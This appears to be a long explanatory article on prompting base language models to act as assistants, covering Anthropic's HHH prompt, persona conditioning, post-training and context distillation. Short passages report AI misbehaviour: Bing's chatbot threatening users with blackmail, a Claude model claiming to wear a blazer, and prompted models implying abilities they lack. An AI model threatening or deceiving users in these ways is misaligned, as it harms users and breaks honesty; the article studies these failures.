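# Prompting base language models to act as a stable AI assistant without fine-tuning

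## How a base language model comes to speak as an assistant

A base language model is a neural network whose only training is to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. Developers turn base models into AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude through post-training, a further round of training that shapes how the model answers people. But a base model can act as an assistant without post-training if someone gives it the right text to continue. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), from the AI company Anthropic, describes a usable assistant made by placing fourteen example conversations (the "HHH prompt", for helpful, honest and harmless) before the user's message. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar approach at DeepMind with a model called Gopher. Neither group considered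 the result fully dependable. How steady such an assistant can be, and what post-training adds to it, both depend on how a model trained only to predict text comes to write as a particular speaker.

### Predicting text

Pretraining starts by splitting text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens w₁ … wₙ, the network outputs a probability for every token that might come next, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). Training then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers inside it, to raise the probability of the token that did come next. Gopher has 280 billion weights and was trained this way on 300 billion tokens of web pages, books, news and code. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, P(X) = ∏ P(Xᵢ | X₁ … Xᵢ₋₁).

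This procedure rewards true or useful sentences only to the extent that the people who wrote the training text tended to write them. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes the ideal end point, in which the data is representative, training fully converges, and the model's probabilities match the frequencies with which people continue a given text.

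To generate text, a program draws one token at random from the model's predicted distribution, appends it, runs the model on the longer text and repeats. Because the draws are random, the same opening can lead to very different texts. Rae and colleagues gave Gopher the bare question "What am I thinking?" three times. One run produced a first-person account of lying awake at 12:37 on a Friday night. Another produced something like a blog post about films to see after the Golden Globes, and the last produced a string of more questions, beginning with "Where am I headed?"

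These are reasonable predictions. A question with no surrounding text could begin a forum thread, a quiz or a diary entry, and in a quiz the next line is likely to be another question. The same thing happens with requests. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, gave an example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). Asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, the base model GPT-3 might continue with requests to explain gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, as if the prompt came from a list of such requests on a web page.

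### From completion to conversation

The solution is to change the text that comes before the question. Large language models are capable of in-context learning, which means they can continue a pattern after seeing a few examples of it in the text, with no change to their weights. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, call this the ability to "carry on in the same vein". To build a dialogue agent from it, they add only a program that interleaves the model's text with the user's and a dialogue prompt. The prompt typically sets the scene, briefly describes the part the agent plays, and then shows sample dialogue between the agent and a user.

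The program keeps a transcript of the conversation. It writes the user's message after a label such as "Human:", adds the label "Assistant:" on a new line, and sends the whole transcript to the model, which is likely to continue it with a reply. Because such a transcript would normally go on to another "Human:" line, a model left running will write that line too and make up the user's next message. The program therefore watches for a stop sequence, cuts the text there, and waits for the user. Askell and colleagues used the literal string "Human:" as the stop sequence. When the user replies, the program adds the new message to the transcript and sends the model the full conversation again.

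To a base model, both sides of that transcript are text to predict. Base models have not been trained to take turns, so *The Assistant Axis* (2026) had them complete openings such as "My job is to" instead of interviewing them, and classified the completions.

The effect of the labels depends on the model. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several base models 500 mathematics questions and had another model judge whether each response tried to answer the question or just continued the text. The Llama and DeepSeek base models answered more often when given a short template that described a conversation between a User and an Assistant and then opened the Assistant's turn. Without a template, DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often of all the models, so Liu and colleagues call it a nearly pure base model. Unlike the others, the Qwen2.5 base models answered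 100% of the questions without a template. On five mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% with the bare question and 0.0% with the User-and-Assistant template.

Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers included question-and-answer text in its pretraining data. If so, a "base" model may already have been trained on a lot of assistant-like text, and researchers could wrongly credit a prompt for behavior the model learned in pretraining. A model from 2021 is less likely to have this problem, but it is also much weaker.

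### Conditioning as an update over speakers

A prompt conditions the probabilities that a language model assigns to text. Without a prompt, the model gives P(X), the probability of a text X. With a context C before the text, it gives P(X|C), the probability of X given C. The weights are the same in both cases. Askell and colleagues describe the effect as imposing a prior, meaning that the model takes on the style and persona implicit in the prompt.

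Kang and colleagues write out what that involves. Let c be the dialogue so far, u the next utterance, and z everything about the speaker that the text leaves unstated, such as character, mood, beliefs and aims. Then

p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz.

The prediction is an average over possible speakers, with more weight on speakers who fit the dialogue so far. By Bayes' rule, the weight p(z | c) of speaker type z given dialogue c is proportional to p(c | z) p(z), where p(c | z) is the probability of the dialogue if it included that type of speaker and p(z) is the weight that type had beforehand.

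To illustrate the arithmetic with an invented example, suppose that only three kinds of speaker could be writing the replies: a courteous helper, a casual forum poster and a mocker. The starting weights are 0.70 for the poster, 0.20 for the mocker and 0.10 for the helper, because forum posters are common in the training text and courteous helpers are rare. The prompt begins with a polite transcript, followed by a user turn full of insults. The likelihoods below are relative, since the exact probability of any particular page is tiny and only the ratios matter.

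| Speaker | Starting weight | Likelihood of polite transcript | Weight after transcript | Likelihood of hostile turn | Weight after hostile turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courteous helper | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Forum poster | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| Mocker | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.13 |

For the helper, the first update is 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.060. The poster gets 0.021 and the mocker 0.002, and dividing each by their sum, 0.083, gives the weights after the transcript. The helper's weight rises from 0.10 to about 0.72, the largest of the three. The insults come next. People insult each other far more often in forum quarrels than in exchanges with a courteous helper, so the insults are evidence about what kind of page this is, even though the user wrote them. Repeating the calculation lowers the helper's weight to 0.19, not far above where it started.

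The chance of a civil reply depends on how much weight each character has. Suppose the helper is civil 95% of the time, the poster 40% and the mocker 5%. The chance of a civil reply is then 38.5% without the transcript, 79% with it, and 46% after the insults.

A longer prompt makes the persona more resistant to insults. If a second polite transcript added independent evidence of the same strength, the probability of the helper persona would be 0.98 before the insults and 0.84 after them. This is one reason to expect a prompt with fourteen conversations to maintain a persona more reliably than a prompt with one.

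This example is simplified, so it can show the direction of an effect but not its size. A real model contains no table of three types, and if one person had written both transcripts, the second would not really count as independent evidence. Whether models do anything like Bayesian updating is a research question. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) models in-context learning this way, with "latent concepts" in place of the example's speakers. There is also a proof that an ideal predictor will perform such inference when its training text comes from a mixture of simple random processes (hidden Markov models) and some further conditions hold. But the proof does not cover arbitrary prompts in ordinary language, as *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) explains.

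### Simulators and characters

If the prompt determines which character speaks, that character is distinct from the model. The pseudonymous writer janus built an influential account on this distinction in *Simulators* (2022), which calls a model trained on prediction a simulator and the characters in its text simulacra. A character is related to the model roughly as a person sitting an exam is related to the laws of physics, in that the person's wrong answers don't show a fault in the laws. One bad reply is therefore evidence about a character under a particular prompt, and janus thought that people kept mistaking such evidence for facts about the model. When the scene in the text changes, characters can vanish and others take their place. Shanahan and colleagues add that the model need not have settled on one character at any point. They compare this to a game of twenty questions in which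 a dialogue agent claims to have thought of an object and names one at the end. If the user regenerates that last response, the agent will sometimes name a different object that is equally consistent with its earlier answers. They take no position on whether anything inside the network corresponds to these characters. The account describes behaviour and does not establish how far a good prompt can narrow the range of characters.

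### What post-training changes

Post-training works on the same range of characters by changing the model's weights. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model still predicts tokens, but on curated dialogues where an assistant answers well. This stage uses far less text than pretraining. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) gives an example of about 0.6 billion tokens, against 4 trillion in pretraining. Preference training often follows. People compare pairs of answers, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation, a shortcut, trains on the pairs without a reward model.

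OpenAI trained GPT-3 further with demonstrations, rankings and reinforcement learning, and called the resulting models InstructGPT. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reports that OpenAI's labellers preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They also preferred InstructGPT when GPT-3 was given a prefix meant to make it follow instructions. This is early evidence that a prompt does not close the gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT, although it covers only the prefix OpenAI tried.

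According to Kang and colleagues, post-training makes the personality part of z in their formula largely independent of the context c. In the invented example, the helper would start with nearly all the weight, and a few insults would barely reduce that weight. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that post-training mainly draws out and refines one of the characters that the base model could already produce. They also discuss a stricter view, that fine-tuning is simply conditioning with training examples as the evidence, but judge it somewhat too strong for the facts.

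Even a model with extensive post-training can still depend on the chat template, the special markers that normally set off the user's and the assistant's turns, to respond as an assistant. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a plain request for a poem about cats without the template. The model continued the text much as a base model might, treating the request as a field in a programming notebook's file and producing more of the notebook's metadata instead of a poem.

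### Four meanings of "stable"

A prompted assistant can be stable in one way but not another, and researchers who call a persona stable have often measured only one of four kinds of stability.

The most basic requirement is that the model follow the dialogue format, writing the assistant's turn and then stopping so the user can reply. Askell and colleagues excluded completely unprompted models from their tests with human raters because such models would be very unlikely to follow the format or produce the stop sequence.

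Stable conduct means that the assistant is as helpful, polite and careful in the thirtieth turn as in the first, when nobody is trying to disrupt its behavior. The prompt stays fixed while the conversation grows, so the prompt's description of the assistant makes up less and less of the text the model is continuing. Shanahan and colleagues expect the later dialogue to extend or overwrite that description. Kang and colleagues, who used base models to simulate human speakers, warn that a speaker's intentions can fade over long contexts.

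An assistant can behave well without giving a consistent account of what it is. Marks and colleagues mention a Claude model that, while running a vending business, promised to deliver to a customer "in person" and said it was wearing a navy blue blazer. The model had been post-trained and was eager to help, but it was wrong about having a body. A base model has fewer examples of how assistants describe themselves, at least if its training text dates from before chatbots were common. Šekrst found that assistants' stock denials of an inner life were almost absent from the pretraining text she examined but frequent in the post-training data.

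Resistance is how well the model keeps its persona when the conversation contains text that better fits a different one. The hostile turn in the example is a mild case. A user may write such text deliberately or drift into a familiar kind of story by accident. Shanahan and colleagues point out that the training text is full of rejected lovers and of rogue AI systems that attack people to protect themselves, and that a conversation resembling one of those plots makes the matching character more likely to appear. This can still happen after post-training. In February 2023, users of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on a version of OpenAI's GPT-4, reported that it had threatened them with blackmail and declared its love for them.

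## Anthropic's 2021 prompt of fourteen example conversations

Two Anthropic researchers, Catherine Olsson and Jared Kaplan, wrote the HHH prompt in 2021. It is about 4,600 words long and consists of a short description of an assistant followed by fourteen invented conversations. Askell and colleagues call the writing ad hoc. Olsson and Kaplan finished it before the team had built any tests, and they did not optimize the prompt for those tests.

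The prompt took up most of the models' 8,192-token context window. When the team later filled the remaining space with other text, only about 1,500 tokens fit. A conversation with the prompted assistant could therefore run to roughly a thousand words before some text had to be cut, which limits what the experiments can show about long conversations.

### What the prompt says about the assistant

The full text is on GitHub, where jareddk posted it in *HHH Prompt used for instilling helpful, honest behavior in language models*, next to the instructions for the people who would chat with the models. The prompt's opening paragraph introduces "a series of dialogues between various people and an AI assistant". It describes an assistant that tries to be helpful, polite, honest and "humble-but-knowledgeable", adds caveats when it is unsure, and doesn't let caution get too much in the way of being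 useful.

In the first conversation, a user asks whether it is important to add salt when making spaghetti. Other users want a famous string theory abstract explained, a nested Python dictionary flattened, or a poem that is skeptical of marriage. One has just had a job interview and asks what it means that the company would like "to chat". In the longest conversation, a user is upset about how a friend is raising her child, and the assistant gives fifteen replies, many of them short questions like a counselor's. The prompt therefore includes at least one example of the assistant keeping the same manner throughout a long conversation.

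The prompt uses the term "AI" twice, both times in its opening paragraph. In the fourteen conversations, the assistant never calls itself an AI, and no user asks what it is. When the assistant talks about its limits, it sounds like a well-read friend. Asked about the June 1996 election in Bangladesh, it says its memory is "a bit hazy" and suggests Google or Wikipedia. It tells a user with a tingling hand that it has no medical training. After reciting a poem by Yeats, it warns that it may have misremembered the words.

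A person could have written any of these lines. The assistant comes closest to placing itself outside humanity when it mentions moral questions that "current human cultures still disagree on", but a human could write that too. It never mentions that it is software, that it has no body or that it cannot open a web page. As in the earlier Bayesian example, the conversations are strong evidence that the helper is courteous but almost no evidence about whether it is a human or a machine. Only the prompt's opening paragraph addresses that question, and it comes thousands of words before a real user's first message.

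Askell and colleagues describe the assistant in these conversations as always polite, helpful and accurate, but it makes a few small mistakes. It misspells "Hare" as "Hair" in the title of the Yeats poem, it doesn't correct a user who thinks Thomas Jefferson wrote most of the US Constitution, and its lesson on Python loops has a capital letter that would stop the code from running. A base model has no way to distinguish these mistakes from intended behavior.

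The prompt also contains no refusal of a harmful request, because no user makes one. In the closest example, a user asks whether women should stay home and be housewives, and the assistant declines to say what people "should" do. The user demands the right answer, then complains that this is frustrating, and the assistant finally cites the United Nations on women's right to work outside the home. The assistant resists some pressure here, but only to avoid giving a moral verdict.

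Even so, Askell and colleagues observed that prompted models often avoided harmful behavior, which they attribute to the personality the prompt conveys. This would be expected if the model infers a character from the transcripts instead of copying particular answers, since such a considerate character would probably not help build a bomb. But the model has to infer that limit, because nothing in the prompt shows where the assistant's willingness to help "with almost anything" should end.

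### Choosing between written answers

The team trained seven models for these experiments, ranging from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, on 400 billion tokens each. All seven are very weak by 2026 standards, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. The changes in scores with model size are more informative, because they give some indication of what a prompt might do for a stronger model.

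The first test used about 200 comparisons, roughly fifty each for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness and fifty for other behavior. Each one pairs a query with a better and a worse response, and the model passes if it favors the better one. Askell and colleagues did not simply ask which response had the higher probability, because long responses have low probabilities whatever their quality. For a query q and response a, they computed

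I(a, q) = log [P(a|q) / P(a)],

which measures how much more likely the response becomes once the model has seen the query. A response that would be equally likely after any query scores zero.

Larger models did somewhat better on this test even without the prompt. The prompt raised scores and made them increase more steeply with model size. Harmlessness improved too, although the prompt has no examples of the assistant resisting a harmful request. Askell and colleagues called this "mildly encouraging but unsurprising", since larger models are generally better at picking up implicit patterns from context.

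The result warrants caution for two reasons. First, Olsson and Kaplan wrote the prompt before the test existed, but they also helped write the test, so both probably reflect their idea of a good answer. Second, the model only had to rank two responses that people had already written. A model can assign more probability to the better response and still write something worse than either.

The honesty results illustrate the second problem. The models did best on honesty, which the team found ironic because the same models made things up in conversation. The questions rewarded partly accuracy and partly expressions of humility, regardless of how much the particular model knew. A model could therefore score well by recognizing what a modest person would say.

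The team also tested the models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions designed so that larger models would do worse. Context distillation, which trains the prompt's effect into the weights, slightly improved the largest models' results. Prompting with a few sample questions from TruthfulQA helped much more than the fourteen conversations with a generally honest assistant, which suggests that the models picked up the form of the task more readily than honesty as a trait.

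### Toxicity and the extra human turn

To measure toxicity, the researchers took 1,000 sentence openings from a public dataset, half of them labeled toxic, and had each model write 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens. A classifier scored each continuation from 0 to 1. Without the prompt, larger models wrote more toxic text. The prompt lowered the scores, and for the toxic openings the reduction grew with model size and became clear at about 12 billion parameters.

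But the two conditions differed in more than the fourteen conversations. The unprompted model received only the opening of a sentence, while the prompted model received the HHH prompt, followed by a user's request to finish the sentence with "something non-toxic" and the start of a reply in which the assistant agreed to give a harmless completion. Some of the reduction may come from that request. Measuring how much would require giving the request to a model without the fourteen conversations, which none of the team's three conditions (plain, prompted and distilled) did.

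In this experiment, the prompted models tended to finish the sentence and then write the human's next message, typically something like "Thanks! This looks great!" Because only 20 tokens were scored, a friendly message of that length made up a large share of the text. For toxic openings, these invented messages lowered the average toxicity by more than the prompt did. Askell and colleagues therefore blocked the models from producing the label "Human:" or the row of dashes that separates conversations in the prompt.

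Ordinary use requires a stop sequence for the same reason: the model continues past the assistant's reply and writes the user's next message. The invented messages were friendly because several of the users in the prompt are appreciative. One says "Ah, OK, thanks" after the assistant paraphrases a paragraph about a lightbulb. Anyone who scores the raw output of a prompted base model may therefore be crediting the assistant for friendliness in the invented user messages.

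### What human judges preferred

For the largest experiment, Anthropic hired US workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and asked them to chat with the models about any text-based task. At each turn, two models wrote replies and the worker picked the more helpful and honest one. The program randomized which reply came first and slowed the faster model to match the slower one, so workers could not easily tell the models apart. The team collected about 6,000 judgments.

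Unprompted models would rarely keep to the dialogue format, so the researchers instead compared the full prompt with a version containing only one example conversation, using the two largest models. The table gives some of the results.

| Model | Compared with | Share of judgments won |
|---|---|---|
| 200M, full prompt | 52B, full prompt | 0.16 |
| 800M, full prompt | 52B, full prompt | 0.25 |
| 3B, full prompt | 52B, full prompt | 0.34 |
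| 13B, full prompt | 52B, full prompt | 0.45 |
| 13B, one conversation | 13B, full prompt | 0.44 |
| 52B, one conversation | 52B, full prompt | 0.47 |

Removing thirteen of the fourteen conversations made little difference. The 52-billion-parameter model with the short prompt won 47% of the time, where 50% would mean that the workers had no preference. Askell and colleagues say only that the shorter prompt "seems to hurt performance", and a rough calculation supports their caution. If 6,000 judgments were divided evenly among the 14 pairings in the full results, each pairing would have about 430, with a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points. The 47% could therefore easily be chance, while the smaller model's 44% probably reflects a real difference.

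This doesn't show that one example keeps an assistant nearly as stable as fourteen. The workers barely preferred the 52-billion-parameter model to one a quarter of its size. The team didn't believe the two were equally capable, and blamed the result on the workers' limited instructions and their incentive to finish quickly. The workers could have missed other differences too. Each conversation also yielded only about three to five judgments, so most ended long before a persona had time to drift, and the workers weren't instructed to try to break it. The experiment therefore hardly tested the earlier argument that many examples should make a persona harder to dislodge.

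The human experiment also doesn't show how much people prefer a prompted model to an unprompted one, because every model in it had either some version of the prompt or the distilled equivalent. Even so, the paper's list of contributions includes the claim that people significantly preferred prompted models.

### The cost to small models

A prompt that makes a model behave better could also make it less capable, a loss that Askell and colleagues call an alignment tax. They tested for this on HumanEval and QuixBugs, two sets of programming problems in which the model writes a Python function, using models further trained on 100 billion tokens of Python code. With the prompt, the smaller models did significantly worse, presumably because thousands of words of unrelated conversation interfered with the task. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better.

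The researchers again added text to the prompt, framing each problem as a request to the assistant and starting its reply with "I've tested this function myself so I know that it's correct". Code that follows such a sentence in the training data is probably better than average, so this line alone might explain some of the gain. The line is also false, since the model had no way to run code, even though the prompt being evaluated was meant to produce an honest assistant.

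On a third test, Lambada, in which a model predicts the last word of a passage from a story, the prompt slightly lowered scores at every model size. Changes in spacing and punctuation affected the scores far more than the prompt did. Askell and colleagues hoped the prompt might at least make the models less sensitive to such details, but it didn't.

These results suggest that a model must be fairly large to use a long dialogue prompt without performing worse because of it. Current base models are well above that size, so the loss on programming problems is unlikely to be an obstacle for them.

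### An "honest-seeming facade"

Askell and colleagues see a deeper limit to prompting. They want an assistant to be honest about its own abilities, but they worry that a prompted model will present "an honest-seeming facade in imitation of its training data", for example by implying that it can book a flight.

When someone in the training text asks a helpful assistant to book a flight, the assistant is usually a person with a telephone or a computer, who would naturally ask about dates. A base model that has inferred a helpful assistant from the prompt will tend to reply the same way. That reply is a good prediction of the text, but it falsely implies that the system can book flights. Nothing in the fourteen conversations would discourage it, since the assistant never has to turn down a task because it lacks the means.

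The assistant's modest remarks have the same weakness. "I don't have medical training" is a sensible thing for the character to say, but given this prompt, a model that had memorized every medical textbook would be just as likely to write it as one that knew no medicine. Askell and colleagues make this point when they define honesty, writing that imitating a humble expert is not sufficient.

Olsson and Kaplan could probably have fixed this example by adding a conversation in which the assistant explains that it is a language model and cannot book anything. But the explanation would be accurate because they knew the model couldn't book anything. If a user asked about an ability that the prompt didn't cover, the model would again produce whatever an assistant seemed likely to say. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on example dialogues has much the same problem because it also teaches by imitation,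 although it can use many more examples than a prompt.

The paper mentions two other limits. A prompt may only get a model to blend behaviors already in its training data, in which case the assistant would never be better than the people it imitates. Developers were also already starting to combine text prediction with reinforcement learning and other methods, and a prompt designed for a pure text predictor might not work the same way on the resulting models.

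Discussions of prompted assistants often start with the HHH prompt, but Askell and colleagues did not measure how often the prompted models called themselves an AI and how often they claimed to be a person. Identifying itself correctly is one of the things that such an assistant most needs to get right. The human judges had little reason to ask about it, because the team had told them in the heading of their instructions that they were helping to train an AI assistant. The flight example shows that the team had noticed false claims about abilities, but it gives no rate for those either.

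### The argument that the character was empty

If the prompt doesn't say what the assistant can do, the model has to fill that in. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2025) argues in *the void*, an essay on the history of the HHH persona, that the prompt left nearly everything about the character for the model to fill in.

When a base model continues an article by a well-known columnist, it can draw on a great deal of text by and about that person and similar people. It had no such text to draw on for the HHH assistant, because general-purpose AI assistants of the kind the prompt describes did not exist in 2021. Anthropic's training data was mostly web pages and books, with smaller amounts of material such as Stack Exchange answers, film scripts and chat logs about the Ubuntu operating system. It would have contained many examples of people helping others, and many fictional robots.

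The prompt describes the assistant's manner and little else. It leaves out what the assistant wants, what it cares about apart from being useful, and why it is happy to help with almost anything. A model asked about any of these must draw on its training data for an answer, and it may draw on a different part each time.

nostalgebraist argues that calling the assistant an "AI assistant", or stating in the prompt that it is a language model, does very little to fill the gap. A language model can produce the words of almost any speaker, so a reader told that one is producing the assistant's words learns almost nothing about what those words will be.

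Finally, once companies had released real assistants, transcripts of them and commentary about them spread across the web and into new training data, which later models could use to fill in the character. This material includes much writing about AI systems that deceive or attack people, and the essay suggests that such writing could help produce the behavior it warns about.

Parts of this were familiar by 2025. *janus simulators*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, credits nostalgebraist with the earlier observation that ChatGPT was a GPT model simulating a character, the Helpful, Harmless, and Honest Assistant. Anthropic lists the essay among the forerunners of its 2026 persona selection model, described earlier (Marks and colleagues).

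In a reply under the essay, Richard Ngo says he thinks it describes personas in general, including human ones. Knowing that he is "Richard" doesn't tell him how to respond to an essay, so he works out a response that fits a few things he believes about himself, such as that he is polite and seeks the truth. A child who wants to be polite starts with only a vague idea of what that involves and fills it in over the years. This is a fair point about how characters develop, but it may understate a difference that matters for prompting. A person keeps the same body, needs and memories while the details get filled in, whereas a prompted base model starts every conversation from the same 4,600 words, with nothing carried over from earlier ones.

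David Krueger asked whether "the void" is just a new name for underspecification that causes an inner alignment failure, in which a trained system ends up with goals its developers did not intend. He also thought it unclear how far a model should count as having one coherent persona. Much of the essay's description would still apply under the other name, because a prompt that fits many different characters will produce different characters.

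The sharpest disagreement was over the claim that writing about dangerous AI makes AI more dangerous. The commenter evhub agreed with most of the essay but thought that post-training "massively" outweighs any such effect. In evhub's simplified picture of one good persona and one bad one, more discussion of misaligned AI in the pretraining data might shift their relative weights by a couple of bits, while post-training has an effect many orders of magnitude greater. Vivek Hebbar thought this argument reduces the worry by a factor of two at best, because real training may be very far from Bayesian updating.

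Even if evhub's argument is right about trained assistants, it doesn't apply to base models that are only prompted, because they have had no post-training to outweigh the effect of their pretraining data. A shift of two bits changes the odds by a factor of four. In the invented example from the previous section, the polite transcript raised the courteous helper's weight to 0.72, and a two-bit shift against the helper would lower it to about 0.39. The content of the pretraining data should therefore matter more for prompted base models than for the assistants that companies release.

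janus, the author of *Simulators*, raised a possibility that bears directly on recent base models. Suppose that a model's training data includes many accounts of Sydney, as Microsoft's Bing chatbot called itself when it threatened users in 2023. When a prompt asks this model to act as a chatbot, it might start to play Sydney, since Sydney is one of the best-known examples of a chatbot it has seen. A base model from 2021 had to invent an AI assistant out of fiction and human helpers. One from 2026 has seen millions of words from real assistants, which should make the character easier to find and the claim to be an AI more likely. It may also inherit those assistants' names and bad habits.

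Chris Leong thought that the void had already shrunk, because AI companies now write detailed specifications of how their models should behave. Someone prompting a base model could use such a document too, since current models can read far more than 8,192 tokens. nostalgebraist seems unconvinced that things are improving, and wrote in the title of a set of "subjective observations" published in April 2026 that assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent.

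The 2021 experiments cannot settle whether nostalgebraist's claim is true, because Askell and colleagues tried only one character. In a more direct test, researchers would give the same base model two prompts of equal length, each containing fourteen conversations. One prompt would feature an AI assistant and the other a well-documented human. The researchers would then ask both characters about things their prompts leave out. If the claim is true, the human character should answer much more consistently.

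## Context distillation: training the prompt's effect into the weights

The HHH prompt is roughly 6,700 tokens long and has to precede every exchange, so when a user asks a 20-token question, the model processes more than 300 times as much prompt as question. A program can save some of that work by storing the model's internal results for the prompt and reusing them, but the stored results take up memory and the prompt still fills most of the context window. Askell and colleagues wanted to keep the prompt's effect without its text. Their method, context distillation, trains the model to make roughly the same predictions without the prompt as it made with it.

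### Conditioning compared with fine-tuning

Fine-tuning the model on the fourteen conversations as ordinary training text would be simpler than context distillation, but the result would differ from prompting even if the training went well. The dataset is also tiny, at 4,600 words, and a model trained on it repeatedly may lose other abilities.

Askell and colleagues illustrate the difference between conditioning and fine-tuning with counting. A model that has just read the list 1, 2, … 63 assigns very high probability to 64 as the next number. This is conditioning, P(X|C), where C is the list. A model that is instead fine-tuned on the list and then starts on an empty page does not assign high probability to 64, because fine-tuning changes P(X), the model's distribution over texts in general, and the training text starts at 1. In their experiment, the fine-tuned models became very confident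 about continuing a count once it was under way, but they never learned to start with 64, however long they were trained.

Fine-tuning on the HHH prompt teaches a model to predict documents that introduce a series of dialogues and then move on to a question about salt in spaghetti water. A developer instead wants the model to predict a new conversation as it would if the prompt's fourteen conversations were in its context.

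### The loss

Context distillation trains on those expectations directly. Its loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

L(θ) = D_KL(p₀(X|C) || p_θ(X)).

Here p₀ is the original model with its weights frozen, C is the prompt, and X is a piece of text from a large corpus. The model in training is p_θ, where θ stands for its weights, and it sees X without C. Researchers call p₀ the teacher and p_θ the student. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution Q is from another, P:

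D_KL(P || Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)].

The sum is over the possible next tokens x. The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

Suppose the text so far is "Assistant: I am". With the prompt, the model's most likely next word might be "an", as in "an AI assistant". Without the prompt, it might be "a", which could begin almost any description of a person.

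| Next token | With prompt, P | Without prompt, Q | P ln(P/Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "an" | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.877 |
| "a" | 0.25 | 0.60 | −0.219 |
| anything else | 0.05 | 0.20 | −0.069 |

The last column adds up to a divergence of about 0.59 nats. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce it by raising the probability of "an" and lowering the other two. If the student's probabilities reached 0.45, 0.42 and 0.13, the divergence would be about 0.13 nats. It would be zero if they matched the teacher's 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05.

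Ordinary fine-tuning on a text that continued with "an" would push the probability of "an" towards 1. Distillation trains the student to give "an" 0.70 and "a" 0.25, so it learns the prompted model's uncertainty as well as its most likely word. Training makes the same comparison at every token of every text. One set of weights has to fit all of these targets, so in practice the student only approximates the teacher.

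### The 2021 procedure

Half of the team's training text came from the pretraining data and half from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They put the label "Assistant:" before the Stack Exchange answers so the text would resemble a dialogue. They then placed the HHH prompt and the label "Human:" before each sample and ran the 52-billion-parameter model over the whole sequence once.

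At each token, the team saved the model's 50 highest log-probabilities and the corresponding tokens. The vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, so saving the full distribution would have meant storing over a thousand times as many log-probabilities. They combined the remaining tokens into one extra category and computed the loss between teacher and student over these 51 categories. They then fine-tuned models of every size on the saved predictions.

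At each position in the Stack Exchange text, the student learned to match the prompted model's prediction of the next token. The answers people had written served only as context for those predictions.

The 52-billion-parameter model was the teacher for all of Anthropic's students, whatever their size. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) defines context distillation as using the same model for teacher and student, so only the largest student fits the definition. The 200-million-parameter student was copying a model about 260 times its size. Any improvement in the small students therefore mixes the effect of the prompt with the effect of imitating a better model.

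### How close the students came

On the team's own comparisons of better and worse answers, distillation helped more than fine-tuning on the prompt. Most of that advantage disappeared when the team gave the models a short prompt of two example conversations. This fits the counting experiment, since a model fine-tuned on the conversations has learned the pattern but needs a few lines of context to indicate that the pattern has begun.

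Once the models were large, the distilled ones scored about as well on toxicity as the prompted ones. This similarity is less informative than it seems, because both were also explicitly asked for a "non-toxic" sentence. Like the prompted models, the distilled models did slightly worse on Lambada than models without the prompt.

The distilled models had no example conversations in their context, yet human judges chose them almost as often as the prompted models. In head-to-head conversations, the distilled models with 13 and 52 billion parameters each won 46% of the time against the same model with the full prompt. Askell and colleagues call this weak evidence of some degradation. Assuming roughly 430 judgments per pairing, as earlier, either result alone could be chance, but the two together are a little over two standard errors below 50%, so the loss is probably real. It is about as large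 as the loss from cutting the prompt to a single conversation.

### A borderline case

Context distillation changes the weights, so it is technically fine-tuning, but it omits most of the steps that people credit with turning a base model into an assistant. It uses no newly written examples of good behavior, no human ratings and no reward model. For the largest student, nearly everything that training adds about the assistant comes from the fourteen conversations and how the base model already responded to them. The choice of Stack Exchange text and the "Assistant:" label add a little more.

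A distilled assistant therefore keeps the problems that the prompt fails to fix. If the prompted model implies that it can book a flight, distillation trains the student to imply it too. If the prompted model describes itself as an AI in six conversations out of ten, a perfect student will do so at the same rate. So if context distillation succeeds, that mainly supports the view that the assistant was already available in the base model, and it would be little evidence of what human feedback contributes.

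The method does remove the limit on prompt length. Askell and colleagues suggested distilling several contexts in turn, which they compared to giving the model a long-term memory or "pseudo-identity". *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) put part of this into practice by combining several rounds of distillation, which let a model learn from more training examples than its context window could hold. It also extended the method to written instructions and to scratchpads, the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer.

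### Training on the model's own text

The 2021 students trained only on text written by people. In use, a student continues its own replies, so a small slip in one sentence becomes part of the text it uses to predict the next. Researchers call this mismatch between training and use exposure bias. In a persona, it means that one reply out of character makes another more likely.

*Prompt Baking* (Bhargava, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) moved closer to real use by having the prompted teacher write the training text. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) has the student write it instead. The student responds without the prompt, the teacher receives both the prompt and that response, and the loss compares their predictions at each token. The student is therefore corrected in the situations its own outputs lead to.

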